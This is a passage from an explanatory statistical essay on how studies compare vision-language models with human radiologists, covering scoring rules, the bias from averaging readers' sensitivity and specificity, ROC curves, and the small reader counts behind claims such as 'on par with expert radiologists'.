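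Readers who work this out could score higher than equally skilled readers who report their confidence honestly. The same is true of models, so some differences on this index could come from how people and models interpret the scale. Other scoring rules avoid this. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so readers and models do best by reporting the true probability.

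Making the penalty symmetrical is also a choice to treat a confident mistake as being as bad as a confident correct answer is good. If the penalty for a wrong answer were twice the reward for a correct one, readers would need to be more than two thirds sure before answering. This larger penalty might be more appropriate for a dangerous disease, and it would further lower the scores of models that guess a lot.

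### How many radiologists scored 988.7?

Neither The Decoder nor Datta's interview gives the number of radiologists or explains how the researchers combined their scores. The CRASH Lab, Datta's group at Ashoka University, released its own technical report and leaderboard in July 2026 under the title *Radiology's Last Exam 2.0: Are We Ready for Autonomous AI in Radiology?*

The figure of 988.7 seems to be an average over several readers, since it isn't a whole number. If every answer is worth a whole number of points, an average of three readers' totals could round to 988.7, but an average of two, four or five could not. This is weak evidence for three readers, because the weights might include fractions or the researchers might have combined the scores in some other way.

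The number of readers affects whether Claude Fable 5's deficit of 231 points is outside the 95% interval for the human average. With three readers, it would be outside only if the standard deviation of their totals were below about 93 points. With ten readers, the standard deviation would have to be below about 320 points.

A confidence-weighted score can easily vary that much, because one overconfident reader can lose a lot of points. For example, three radiologists might each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence. Two say "I don't know" to the rest and score 1,000 each. The third gives confident wrong answers to the rest and scores 0. Their average is 667, below Claude Fable 5's score, although all three have the same raw accuracy. Removing the third reader would raise the average to 1,000.

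The July results include GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Grok 4.5 as well as the three index leaders. The CRASH Lab plans to add newer models on a rolling basis. Since Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher on v1 than any model had three months earlier, these results could also become outdated quickly.

### Experts, residents and website users

*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) also separates specialists from trainees. It compares expert neuroradiologists, radiology residents and four models on 106 multiple-choice questions from Radiopaedia, the online teaching collection. Its third human baseline is the accuracy of Radiopaedia's users on the same questions.

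The experts averaged 91.5%. GPT-5 scored 23.6 points lower, at about 68%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 21.7 points lower, at about 70%. These newer models were close to or better than the residents in some of the comparisons, and closer to the website's users than to the experts. Depending on the baseline, the same two models would therefore count as worse than specialists or about as good as residents or a community of learners.

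The gap to the experts is much smaller than in the earlier study of five neuroradiologists, where the best VLM was 51 points behind. Both studies took their material from Radiopaedia, but in the earlier one readers and models had to write the diagnosis instead of picking it from a list. The studies also tested different models, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the answer format.

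The study's abstract doesn't include the number of experts or their individual scores. It reports a 95% interval for the experts of 87.7% to 95.3%. If each question had one right-or-wrong expert answer, the interval would be wider, about 86% to 97%, so each question's score must be an average over at least two experts.

That interval seems to come from resampling the questions, which leaves out differences between readers, as in RadLE v1. If there were three experts, Gemini 2.5's score would be outside the interval for experts in general as long as their standard deviation was below about 8.7 points. Scores of 97%, 96% and 81.5% would just reach that limit. Scores with such a high average can't vary much unless one expert is far behind the others, so the gap between this model and experts is probably real. The result for residents is harder to judge because the models scored close to them,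 and a different group of residents could easily have reversed the ranking.

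## Averaging sensitivity and specificity across readers

A multiple-choice quiz gives each reader one score, but a test that asks whether a disease is present gives each reader two, a sensitivity and a specificity. Researchers often average the two separately across readers. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, criticized this practice in *Docs are ROCs*, a preprint from September 2020, because the averages "systematically underestimate the performance of human experts". A model can therefore beat the readers' average sensitivity and specificity while being less skilled than every one of them.

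Feng, Hong and colleagues made the same argument a year earlier in *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019), and thought that almost nobody had noticed the problem.

### Why an ROC curve bows outward

Suppose a radiologist privately gives each X-ray a suspicion score and calls the patient diseased if the score is above some threshold. Healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0, and diseased patients' scores follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation of 2 measures the radiologist's skill, while the threshold t reflects how readily they say yes. Then

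specificity = Φ(t)

sensitivity = Φ(2 − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The ROC curve shows every pair that the radiologist could reach by moving the threshold. It usually has sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal axis.

The curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate starts steep and flattens out. With a high threshold, the radiologist reports only the most suspicious films, and most of those patients are ill. As the threshold falls, the radiologist also reports less suspicious films, and more and more of these come from healthy patients. Sensitivity rises by about 3.6 points for each extra percentage point of false positives at a specificity of 95%, but by only 0.4 points at a specificity of 70%.

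A straight line between two points on such a curve runs below it. The average of two readers is the midpoint of that line, so it lies below the curve too. For any number of readers, if f(α) is the sensitivity at a false positive rate of α, Jensen's inequality gives

average of f(α) < f(average of α)

unless all the readers have the same false positive rate. Feng and colleagues prove that the best possible ROC curve for a given set of information always bows outward, so the argument doesn't depend on bell curves. It can fail for someone who uses the information badly, because their curve may have dents.

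### Two readers with the same skill

In this invented example, two readers both have a separation of 2, but one is strict about saying yes and the other is lenient.

| | Specificity (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 95 | 64 |
| Lenient reader | 70 | 93 |
| Average of the two | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| Model | 82.5 | 82 |
| Either reader, at the average specificity | 82.5 | 86 |

The model beats the readers' average by 3.5 points of sensitivity at the same specificity. But either reader would beat the model by 4 points if they moved their threshold to reach that specificity. The model would also do worse than both readers if its threshold were moved to match their specificities. If its scores also follow bell curves, its sensitivity would be 58% at the strict reader's specificity, compared with that reader's 64%, and 91% at the lenient reader's, compared with 93%.

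Balanced accuracy doesn't fix this, because it also depends on the threshold. The model gets 82.3%, compared with 79.5% and 81.5% for the readers.

The bias grows as the readers' thresholds get further apart. The average would be 0.2 points below the curve with specificities of 80% and 85%, and 2 points below with 75% and 90%. It is 7 points below with the 70% and 95% in this example.

The bias is therefore negligible for many small studies. In the chest X-ray audit, the two radiologists who read the balanced set had specificities of 74% and 86%. If their scores follow bell curves like these, averaging understates their sensitivity by less than half a percentage point.

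The bias can be much larger when doctors set their own standards. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese doctors who judged from prepregnancy checkups whether couples were at risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The doctors ranged from those who called almost no patients high-risk to those who called almost all of them high-risk.

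For a rough idea of the effect, suppose half of these doctors were one standard deviation above the average false positive rate and half were one below it. If they all had an AUC of 0.68, about the same as the algorithm's in that study, their average sensitivity would be 10 points below their shared curve.

### A summary curve borrowed from meta-analysis

Researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test have a similar problem, because different studies use different cutoffs for a positive result. *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta‐Analysis of Sparsity* notes that these differences tend to move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, which makes it less appealing to summarize the two separately. The usual alternative is a summary ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner proposes treating each reader as a study and using the same software.

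The input is each reader's count of true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. The model converts sensitivity and specificity to logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The bivariate model assumes that the logits of readers' true sensitivity and specificity follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. Its five unknowns are the mean and spread of each logit and the correlation between the two. A negative correlation suggests that readers differ in their thresholds. Converting the fitted line back from logits gives a curve relating sensitivity to specificity.

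For the two readers above, the summary curve, a straight line through their logits, gives a sensitivity of 87% at a specificity of 82.5%. The true curve gives 86% and the plain average gives 78.5%, so the summary curve removes almost all of the bias. This is an easy test, though, because both readers' true values are known exactly.

The model accounts for both chance variation in each reader's counts and differences between readers. It gives more weight to readers with more cases because their results vary less by chance. In a blog post of the same name, *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner says that researchers often pool everyone's answers into one table instead, which treats the group as a single reader and ignores the differences between readers.

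That is a good objection to pooling, but answering it doesn't require a summary curve. Multi-reader multi-case analysis can also account for reader variance in plain sensitivities and specificities. Lee and Lee's *MRMCbinary* software, which accompanies a 2026 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, uses yes/no results to compare reading conditions, such as with and without AI.

Such comparisons are also less affected by the averaging bias, because both sides are human averages. If AI help leaves the readers' thresholds equally far apart, most of the bias should cancel. But AI help could also bring the thresholds closer together, which would raise the averages even if no reader became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

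The meta-analysis used to produce a summary curve assumes that each study has different patients, but readers usually see the same cases. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that this makes the variation between cases look too small. In the earlier invented example with 12 readers and 100 shared cases, the correct standard error was 3.2 points. Using only the spread of the readers' scores, as a meta-analysis in effect does, would give about 2 points. The blog post also mentions simulations in which summary curves still underestimated performance.

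### When readers differ in skill

A summary curve is easiest to interpret if the readers have similar skill and differ mainly in their thresholds. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that radiologists diagnosing pneumonia also differ in skill, and that these differences could explain 39% of the variation in their decisions. Less skilled radiologists used lower thresholds, which makes sense if they worry more about missing pneumonia than about overdiagnosing it.

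Differences in both skill and threshold can distort a curve fitted across readers. Suppose a skilled reader with a separation (d′) of 2.5 has a false positive rate of 5% and finds 80% of cases, while a weaker reader with a separation of 1.5 has a false positive rate of 30% and finds 84%. Along a curve through both points, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 30% adds only 4 points of sensitivity. That curve describes the group, but either reader would gain more from the same change. The skilled reader's sensitivity would rise from 80% to 98%, and the weaker reader's from 44% to 84%.

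### Too few readers to fit a curve

Three readers provide only six numbers (three sensitivities and three specificities) to estimate five unknowns, and four readers provide eight. The model can produce a curve from so little data, but the curve's shape may be almost arbitrary.

Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*, warn that these models may fail to reach a solution or give unreliable estimates when there are few studies. Zero counts are also a problem, because a reader who finds every diseased case has a sensitivity of 100%, and the logit of 100% is infinite.

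The recent meta-analysis *Screening and Prognostic Performance of Pre-Pregnancy BMI for Predicting Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* had this problem. It included three to seven studies for each cutoff, and the standard models repeatedly failed. A Bayesian version ran, but its 95% interval for the correlation between sensitivity and specificity went from nearly −0.9 to 0.9, almost the full possible range. The researchers eventually analyzed sensitivity and specificity separately.

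With three radiologists, a summary curve is a reasonable check on whether the plain average is badly biased, but it can't show precisely where the average radiologist's curve lies. Most VLM studies have about this many readers.

### What changed in the published comparisons

Oakden-Rayner re-analyzed reader data from five studies of medical AI. The AI systems were image classifiers from about 2017 to 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare with doctors, but they show how much the choice of method for summarizing readers' scores matters.

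In 2017, Esteva and colleagues compared a skin cancer classifier with the average sensitivity and specificity of a group of dermatologists. *Docs are ROCs* re-analysed the data and placed that average close to the lower edge of the 95% band around the dermatologists' summary curve. Only four dermatologists fall below that edge, so the published average made the group look worse than most of its members. The summary curve is harder for the classifier to beat, but using it doesn't by itself reverse the original result.

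For CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, the re-analysis mainly changed the uncertainty. The original study summarized the performance of four radiologists with an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Their average F1 was 0.387, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.44. In the re-analysis, the region around the summary curve covers sensitivities from about 0.3 to 0.7 at the radiologists' average specificity. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a range this wide suggests that the original interval left out most of the uncertainty from having only four readers.

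A study by Tschandl and colleagues had so many readers that their individual points were illegible on a plot, but separate summary curves for each level of experience made the groups easy to compare. *Docs are ROCs* also re-analyzes readers from the study of MRNet, a knee MRI model, and from a 2020 mammography study by McKinney and colleagues.

### What a randomly assigned patient can expect

Simple averages of sensitivity and specificity are a correct answer to a question about care. Gatsonis and Paliwal, two statisticians whom Oakden-Rayner quotes, therefore go too far when they call it "not methodologically defensible" to draw statistical conclusions from these averages.

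Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes sensitivity and specificity as success rates. If a hospital assigns patients to readers at random, a diseased patient's chance of a correct diagnosis is the average of the readers' sensitivities. The same is true of specificity for a healthy patient.

Suppose the strict and lenient readers each get 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. The table compares their results with two alternatives.

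| Who reads the 2,000 patients | Diseased patients found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| The two readers, with their own thresholds | 157 | 315 |
| The model | 164 | 315 |
| The two readers, with the same threshold | 171 | 315 |

The model would find seven more diseased patients than the current readers, with no more false alarms. This is a real advantage for a hospital that can't change how its readers work, and the plain average shows it correctly. But a hospital that can get its readers to agree on a threshold could find another seven by doing so. A paper that reports only that the model outperforms the average reader would leave out this option.

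According to the theory in Feng and colleagues' 2019 paper, choosing at random between two decision rules, as a hospital does when it assigns patients to readers, generally gives a worse combination of sensitivity and specificity than using one good rule throughout. This loss affects patients, but it comes from inconsistency between readers and doesn't mean that any of them lacks skill.

In their later paper, Feng and colleagues compare each doctor with the algorithm to decide whom to replace, then add up the results for all patients to see what the replacements would achieve. With some doctors replaced, the share of abnormal births that the system caught rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%.

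Agreeing on a threshold may be hard in practice, and it may not be the best policy when readers differ in skill. Chan and colleagues found that policies to improve radiologists' skill did better than uniform decision guidelines.

### Getting a curve from each reader

Researchers can avoid fitting a curve across readers by asking each reader to rate their confidence in every case. Each confidence level then acts as a threshold, so every reader gets their own ROC curve. *The average receiver operating characteristic curve in multireader multicase imaging studies* (Chen and Samuelson, 2014) describes ways to average these curves so that the area under the average curve equals the readers' average AUC. If two readers have the same curve, their average is that curve, even if they use different thresholds.

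Oakden-Rayner objects that doctors rarely give such ratings at work, except in a few tasks like mammography. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) found that readers' confidence scores for CT scans of the colon violated many of the assumptions behind ROC methods.

Ratings may be good enough for a reader study even if they don't resemble ordinary practice. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, radiologists gave both yes/no answers and ratings. On average, the point from a radiologist's yes/no answers was only 0.016 from the ROC curve based on their ratings (95% interval −0.021 to 0.063).

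Without ratings, drawing a curve requires an assumption about its shape. Mastrianni and colleagues had only one average point for the radiologists in each of two mammography datasets, so they assumed that the radiologists' curve had the same shape as the AI's. In a US dataset, where the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%, this gave an AUC of 0.847. Assuming that ratings of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width gives the same AUC. In a Swedish dataset, where sensitivity was 66% and specificity was 89%, the equal-width assumption gives 0.88, while theirs gives 0.85.

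This method also can't undo the averaging bias. If the only available point averages the results of radiologists with different thresholds, a curve through it will be too low.

### Models that answer only yes or no

Most image classifiers give a score, so researchers can move the threshold until the model's specificity matches the readers'. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), this raised the AI's sensitivity from 88.7% at the developer's threshold to 92.1%, compared with 87.5% for the average reader. If the readers' thresholds varied, part of the 4.6-point gap at matched specificity may come from averaging.

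A VLM that answers only yes or no has one operating point, like a human reader. If the VLM has higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the reader, it did better on that test. If it is higher on one and lower on the other, we can't tell from the scores alone which is more skilled.

A simple calculation can sometimes show which of two readers is better without assuming a curve. In the chest X-ray audit, Mistral Small 4 had a sensitivity of 11% and a specificity of 92%, while the radiologist T.T.N. had 86% for both. Mistral is clearly worse despite its higher specificity, because if T.T.N. changed a random 43% of their yes answers to no, their specificity would also be 92% and they would still find 49% of the abnormalities.

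The same calculation is inconclusive for RAD-DINO, the audit's image classifier, which had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 51%, compared with 90% and 74% for L.A. If L.A. changed no answers to yes at random until their specificity fell to 51%, their sensitivity would rise to 93%, still 2 points below RAD-DINO's. Under a bell-curve model, L.A. separates positive from negative cases better than RAD-DINO does (1.9 against 1.7), but this conclusion depends on the model.

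A better solution is to get more than one operating point from the VLM. Researchers can ask it for a probability, or ask the same question many times with randomness and use the share of yes answers as a score. They should check that these scores separate sick patients from healthy ones, since a model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated will still have only one useful point.

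### Plotting each reader as a point

The simplest way to avoid the averaging problem is to plot each reader's sensitivity and false positive rate as a separate point, next to the model's point or curve. In the two-reader example, both points would lie above the model's curve, even though their average lies below it. The plot requires no assumption about whether the readers share a curve, and it works with even two or three readers.

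It also shows whether the readers differ in skill or mostly in their thresholds. Points spread along a rising curve suggest different thresholds, while a reader who finds fewer diseased patients and raises more false alarms than the others is probably less skilled.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) similarly plots a faint curve for each of its 13 readers and a bold one for the average. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, but individual gains ranged from 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity improved for 10 of the 13 readers.

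Each point still needs an error margin. A reader who finds 40 of 50 diseased patients has a sensitivity of 80%, with a standard error of 5.7 points, and their specificity is uncertain too. If a reader were exactly as skilled as the model, their point would fall below the model's curve about half the time by chance, so counting points below the curve can exaggerate how many readers the model beats.

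Feng and colleagues deal with this by drawing a 95% confidence region around each doctor's point. In the stricter of their two methods, the algorithm counts as better only if one point on its curve has a lower false positive rate and a higher sensitivity than every point in that region. Their Bayesian method instead requires a 95% probability that one point on the algorithm's curve is better than the doctor on both measures. By the Bayesian standard, the algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors.

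For a small study, publishing each reader's four counts takes only a few lines. Other researchers can then draw the plot, calculate the plain averages, or fit a summary curve if there are enough readers.

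## Studies with two readers: chest devices and brain MRI

A plot can show the individual scores of two readers, but those scores give almost no information about how a third would do. If all three come from the same population, each is equally likely to have the middle score, so there is a two-thirds chance that the third falls outside the range of the first two. The usual 95% interval for the reader average extends 6.4 times the gap between the two scores on each side of their mean, so readers who score 70% and 74% give an interval of 72% ± 25 percentage points. Two readers with the same score give an interval of zero width, though nobody would expect a third to match them exactly.

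*Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents in Emergency Abdominal Tomography* shows how much the choice of two readers can matter. On 45 CT cases, six residents got 34, 34, 37, 37, 38 and 40 right, and GPT-4o got 37. Of the 15 possible pairs of residents, GPT-4o would score above the pair's average for seven, equal to it for three and below it for five.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed. In their worked example, which compares two kinds of MRI, reducing the number of readers from six to three raises the number of cases needed from 170 to more than 2,000. Two readers is also low for a radiology study. The 51 studies in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator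 Characteristic Curve* had a median of 6 readers and a range of 2 to 258.

### Two radiologists, three models and seven tasks

*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, the study of tubes and lines on 377 chest X-rays, had two radiologist readers and did not average their scores. Both were co-authors, but neither saw the answer key, the models' answers or the other's readings. They viewed the X-rays on 15.6-inch laptops without zoom, to match what the models received, and would probably have done better at a hospital workstation.

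The readers and three VLMs recorded whether each film showed a breathing tube, a feeding tube, a central line (a catheter in a large vein) or a Swan–Ganz catheter, which runs through the heart into the lung artery. They also judged whether each of the first three devices was in a normal position. The table gives balanced accuracies.

| Task | Reader 1 (%) | Reader 2 (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
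| Breathing tube: present? | 97.0 | 97.0 | 83.9 (Gemini) |
| Feeding tube: present? | 95.5 | 95.2 | 69.0 (Claude) |
| Central line: present? | 74.3 | 89.2 | 50.4 (Gemini) |
| Swan–Ganz catheter: present? | 91.5 | 96.7 | 53.4 (Gemini) |
| Breathing tube: position | 64.1 | 74.8 | 50.0 (Claude) |
| Feeding tube: position | 57.4 | 59.0 | 50.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Central line: position | 62.0 | 70.6 | 55.1 (Gemini) |

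Two readers, three models and seven tasks make 42 comparisons, and the researchers ran McNemar's test on each. Even if there were no real differences, 42 tests at the 5% level would produce about two significant results by chance. The researchers therefore multiplied every p-value by 42 (the Bonferroni correction), so a difference was significant only if its original p-value was below about 0.001. The readers scored higher in all 42 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were significant.

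The other nine are not evidence that a model matched a radiologist, because in most of them the model gave the more common answer almost every time. McNemar's test compares total correct answers, and most tubes are in the right place, so a model that labels everything normal gets a high total. On the full set of 4,813 films, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99.2% accurate on breathing-tube position but missed all 10 misplaced tubes, even though it was prompted to choose "abnormal" when uncertain.

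### Testing against each reader separately

A model that scores below both readers also scores below their average, but a model can score below the average and still beat one of them. Comparing the model with each reader separately therefore keeps one strong or weak reader from deciding the result. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, for example, three radiologists looked for a folded bowel on children's X-rays. Their overall specificity of 77.1% was significantly lower than the AI's 81.7%, but two of them scored higher than the AI, at 87.2% and 89%. The AI was significantly better than only the third, who scored 55%.

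Testing readers separately still measures only those readers. If a share p of all radiologists would beat a model, two picked at random would both beat it with probability p², which is 5% when p is 22%. So if both radiologists in a study beat the model, that doesn't rule out the model being better than 78% of radiologists. If ten out of ten beat it, that figure would fall to 26%.

This calculation leaves out the size of the radiologists' wins, which is better evidence. Gemini's balanced accuracy for Swan–Ganz catheters was 53%, close to guessing, while the weaker radiologist scored 91.5%. A third radiologist would have to do far worse than either of these two to score below Gemini. On feeding-tube and central-line position, the weaker radiologist led by only about 7 points, so a third could more easily reverse those results.

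The 42 comparisons are also not independent, because each reader's answers on a task are compared with all three models' answers, so a lucky guess helps that reader three times. Each model's score comes from one run with one prompt. On 103 films, GPT-4o found between 32% and 80% of breathing tubes, depending on the wording of the prompt. When it repeated 50 films three times, the average kappa between its runs was 0.30 for breathing-tube presence, while kappa between the two radiologists was at least 0.80. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the Gemini model was a "Flash Lite" preview, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

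### Where the two radiologists disagreed

Kappa between the readers ranged from 0.924 for the presence of a Swan–Ganz catheter to 0.290 for the position of feeding tubes. Most feeding tubes were in the right place, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, as with the masked films in the chest X-ray audit.

The paper gives each reader's balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure that combines both kinds of error. For feeding tubes, only one number of correct detections fits both figures for each reader, so the counts can be worked out. Of the 38 misplaced tubes, Reader 1 flagged 6, with about two false alarms, and Reader 2 flagged 7, with about one. GPT-4o also flagged 7, but with nearly 40 false alarms.

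The radiologists didn't find more misplaced tubes than GPT-4o, so their advantage on this task comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The pattern is similar for breathing tubes, where the readers found 3 and 5 of the 10 misplaced ones. Gemini found 6, but it also flagged about three quarters of the correctly placed tubes.

Each reader flagged about 8 of roughly 245 feeding tubes, so a kappa of 0.290 means they agreed on about 95% of the tubes but flagged only two or three of the same ones. Their balanced accuracies were still similar, at 57.4% and 59.0%. The small overlap weakens any claim about how well radiologists in general recognize a misplaced feeding tube, because a third reader might flag a different eight or many more.

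Almost every film had a central line, and the published figures are consistent with only 15 films that had none. Reader 1 correctly identified 8 of those 15, and Reader 2 identified 13. Each of these films changes a reader's balanced accuracy by 3.3 points, so the five-film difference accounts for the whole 15-point gap between the readers. Reader 1 was slightly better at finding the lines that were present.

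### Who decided where the tubes were

The answer key came from people other than the two readers. *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2021) describes how 43 radiologists, radiology trainees and hospital medical officers labeled about 30,000 films after a 30-minute training session. About 60% of the films were labeled by one person, about 30% by two and 10% by three. When several people labeled a film, an algorithm combined their labels according to how reliable each person seemed. Experienced labelers checked 5,100 of these combined labels and found discrepancies in about 15%.

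An error rate near that would have little effect on the large gaps, such as those on Swan–Ganz catheters, but it could greatly affect the scores for position, which depend on a few dozen abnormal cases. Each radiologist was scored as missing 31 or 32 misplaced feeding tubes, and some of those tubes may have been mislabeled.

The labelers also followed conventions that another radiologist might not share, such as counting a tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck, as a normally placed breathing tube. They could also zoom in and adjust the contrast, but the two readers in the chest device study could not.

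### Two residents and 100 brain MRI questions

The reference standard matters even more in a study where the right answer may not be visible. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) uses 203 templates to produce 56,953 questions about 3D brain MRI scans. A radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident answered 100 questions, one from each of 100 templates, using a viewer that showed the brain in three planes.

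The radiology resident answered 45 questions correctly and the neurosurgery resident answered 48. They averaged 50.0% on 62 questions that Abbasi and colleagues classify as answerable from the image, and 42.1% on 38 questions whose exact answers came from measurements or clinical records.

The two residents had similar totals but often disagreed. They gave the same answer to 56 questions and were right on 27 of those. Their totals imply that exactly one of them was right on 39 others. The published kappa of 0.40 implies chance agreement of only 27%, which is too low for a test in which 73 of the 100 questions are yes/no. The 27% probably comes from pooling the answers to all types of question. If chance agreement is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on those with four options, kappa is about 0.26.

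On the 11 diagnosis questions, the radiology resident got 5 right and the neurosurgery resident got 8. They agreed on only two questions, and both must have been right on those, because their correct answers total 13, two more than the number of questions. Of the other nine, the neurosurgery resident alone got six right and the radiology resident alone got three. That split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). Abbasi and colleagues attribute the gap to the residents' specialties, but one resident from each is too few to separate the effect of specialty from individual ability or luck.

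### When the answer is not visible in the image

Many of the labels come from FreeSurfer, software that measures the volume of brain structures. One question template is whether the right hippocampus, a structure important for memory, is larger than the population median. This is nearly impossible to judge reliably by eye when the volume is close to the median. The answer also has little to do with disease, since half of all healthy people are below the median.

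Suppose a reader's visual estimates of volume have a correlation of r with the software's measurements, and both follow bell curves. The share of above-or-below-median questions the reader gets right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A reader with r = 0.8, which would be impressive for judging volume by eye, gets 80% right, and a reader with r = 0.5 gets 67%. Either could still be excellent at noticing the severe shrinkage that matters in a clinic.

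Labels that come from clinical tests limit accuracy even when the image is measured perfectly. Some questions ask about a patient's thinking ability or the severity of their Parkinson's symptoms, which are assessed by tests done in person. If everything visible in a scan, taken together, had a correlation of 0.3 with a test score, nobody could get more than about 60% right on whether that score was above the median, so a doctor who scored 60% would be using all the relevant information in the image.

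The human scores are low partly by design. Reviewers of an early version told Abbasi and colleagues that brain volumes were "impossible to judge visually", but the team kept such questions to test whether models can measure what people can't see.

The split between visible and invisible answers is imprecise, though. The group classed as answerable from the image includes templates about whether hippocampal volume is above the median and whether the person is free of Alzheimer's disease. Such labels may also have lowered the residents' 50.0%. The 8-point gap between the two groups of questions has a standard error of at least 7 points, so it is weak evidence that the classification works.

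### Below a score that needs no image

On the 90 questions with fixed options, the residents averaged 48.9%. Abbasi and colleagues compare this with a "text-only" score of 49.4%, which comes from a rule rather than a model. The rule always gives the most common answer to each question template, and the residents had no way of knowing which answers were most common. VLMs that received the questions without images scored 30% to 42%.

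The half-point difference is also tiny. One more correct answer from either resident would have put their average above the rule's score.

A bigger problem is that the two figures come from different mixes of questions. Yes/no questions, which are easier to guess correctly, made up 81% of the 90 questions the residents answered but only about 58% of the 4,454 questions behind the 49.4% figure. The published scores for each format can be reweighted to match the residents' mix.

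| | Yes/no (%) | Four options (%) | Published total (%) | Total with the residents' mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | 52.1 | 35.3 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Most common answer per template | 57.4 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with images | 58.1 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 53.4 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 39.5 | 45.3 |

With the same mix, the best VLM moves from just below the residents to almost 5 points above them, so the scores no longer support the paper's statement that no model in its main comparison beats the clinicians. They don't show that the VLM is better either, because the residents answered only 90 questions and their average could easily be off by 5 points.

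Abbasi and colleagues interpret the residents' low score as a limit on what anyone can see in these scans. They argue that a VLM would have to beat the 49.4%, mainly on questions whose answers aren't visible, to show that it extracts information people can't. They cite the residents' shared mistakes, since only 27 of the 56 answers on which the residents agreed were correct. But two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so two people guessing at random would also be right on about half of the yes/no questions on which they agreed.

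The nature of the labels may limit how well any reader can score, but two residents' scores aren't enough to locate that limit, because inexperience would also lower them. Abbasi and colleagues accept that their result applies to residents and suggest testing at least five board-certified specialists on 250 questions. If those specialists also scored about 50%, the labels would be the likely cause.

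### Who was behind "on par with expert radiologists"?

A comparison with only two readers can also be reported as a claim about experts in general. In August 2025, Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, a report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described the best model in a new study as "on par with expert radiologists". The study, *One Year On* by Hou, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), used 95 quiz questions from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. OpenAI's o1 answered 56 correctly. The experts were two senior radiologists, who answered 55 and 63 correctly.

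o1 answered one more question correctly than one radiologist and seven fewer than the other. The radiologists' scores were 8.4 points apart and averaged 62%, three points above o1. If the two are treated as a sample of radiologists in general, the 95% interval for their average is ±54 points, which rules out only averages below about 8%.

Hou and colleagues concluded more cautiously that there was "no evidence of a statistically significant difference". The p-value of 0.99 they report for both comparisons must include a correction for multiple comparisons, because McNemar's test can't give a p-value above about 0.48 for a difference of seven questions, however the mistakes overlap. The 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the scores were nearly identical.

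The data also do not show that o1 and either radiologist are equivalent within a margin of 10 points. If the model and the radiologists made their mistakes independently, the 90% interval for o1's score runs from 11 points below the first radiologist's to 13 points above it, and from 19 points below the second radiologist's to 4 points above it.

An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluation of GPT Large Language Model Performance on RSNA 2023 Case* (Mukherjee, Hou and colleagues), compared GPT-4V with five radiologists and three residents on 72 questions from the previous year's meeting. On questions that depended on the image, the radiologists scored 59% and the model 39%, but even this 20-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

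These quizzes also include text, and a model can answer many of the questions from that text. GPT-4V scored 50% from the text alone and 38% from the images alone. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first mainstream model to do significantly better on that exam when it received the images. The o1 model is older, so its 56 correct answers may come more from the written descriptions than from reading scans.

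## What human baseline studies report and leave out

Hou and colleagues published both radiologists' scores, so readers can judge how well results from two people support the claim "on par with expert radiologists". Many papers report less detail. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that include most VLMs. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

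Wei and colleagues drew their criteria from research on AI evaluation and from measurement theory, the study of what a test score measures and how reliably. They turned the criteria into recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, and into a checklist that they applied to the 115 studies.

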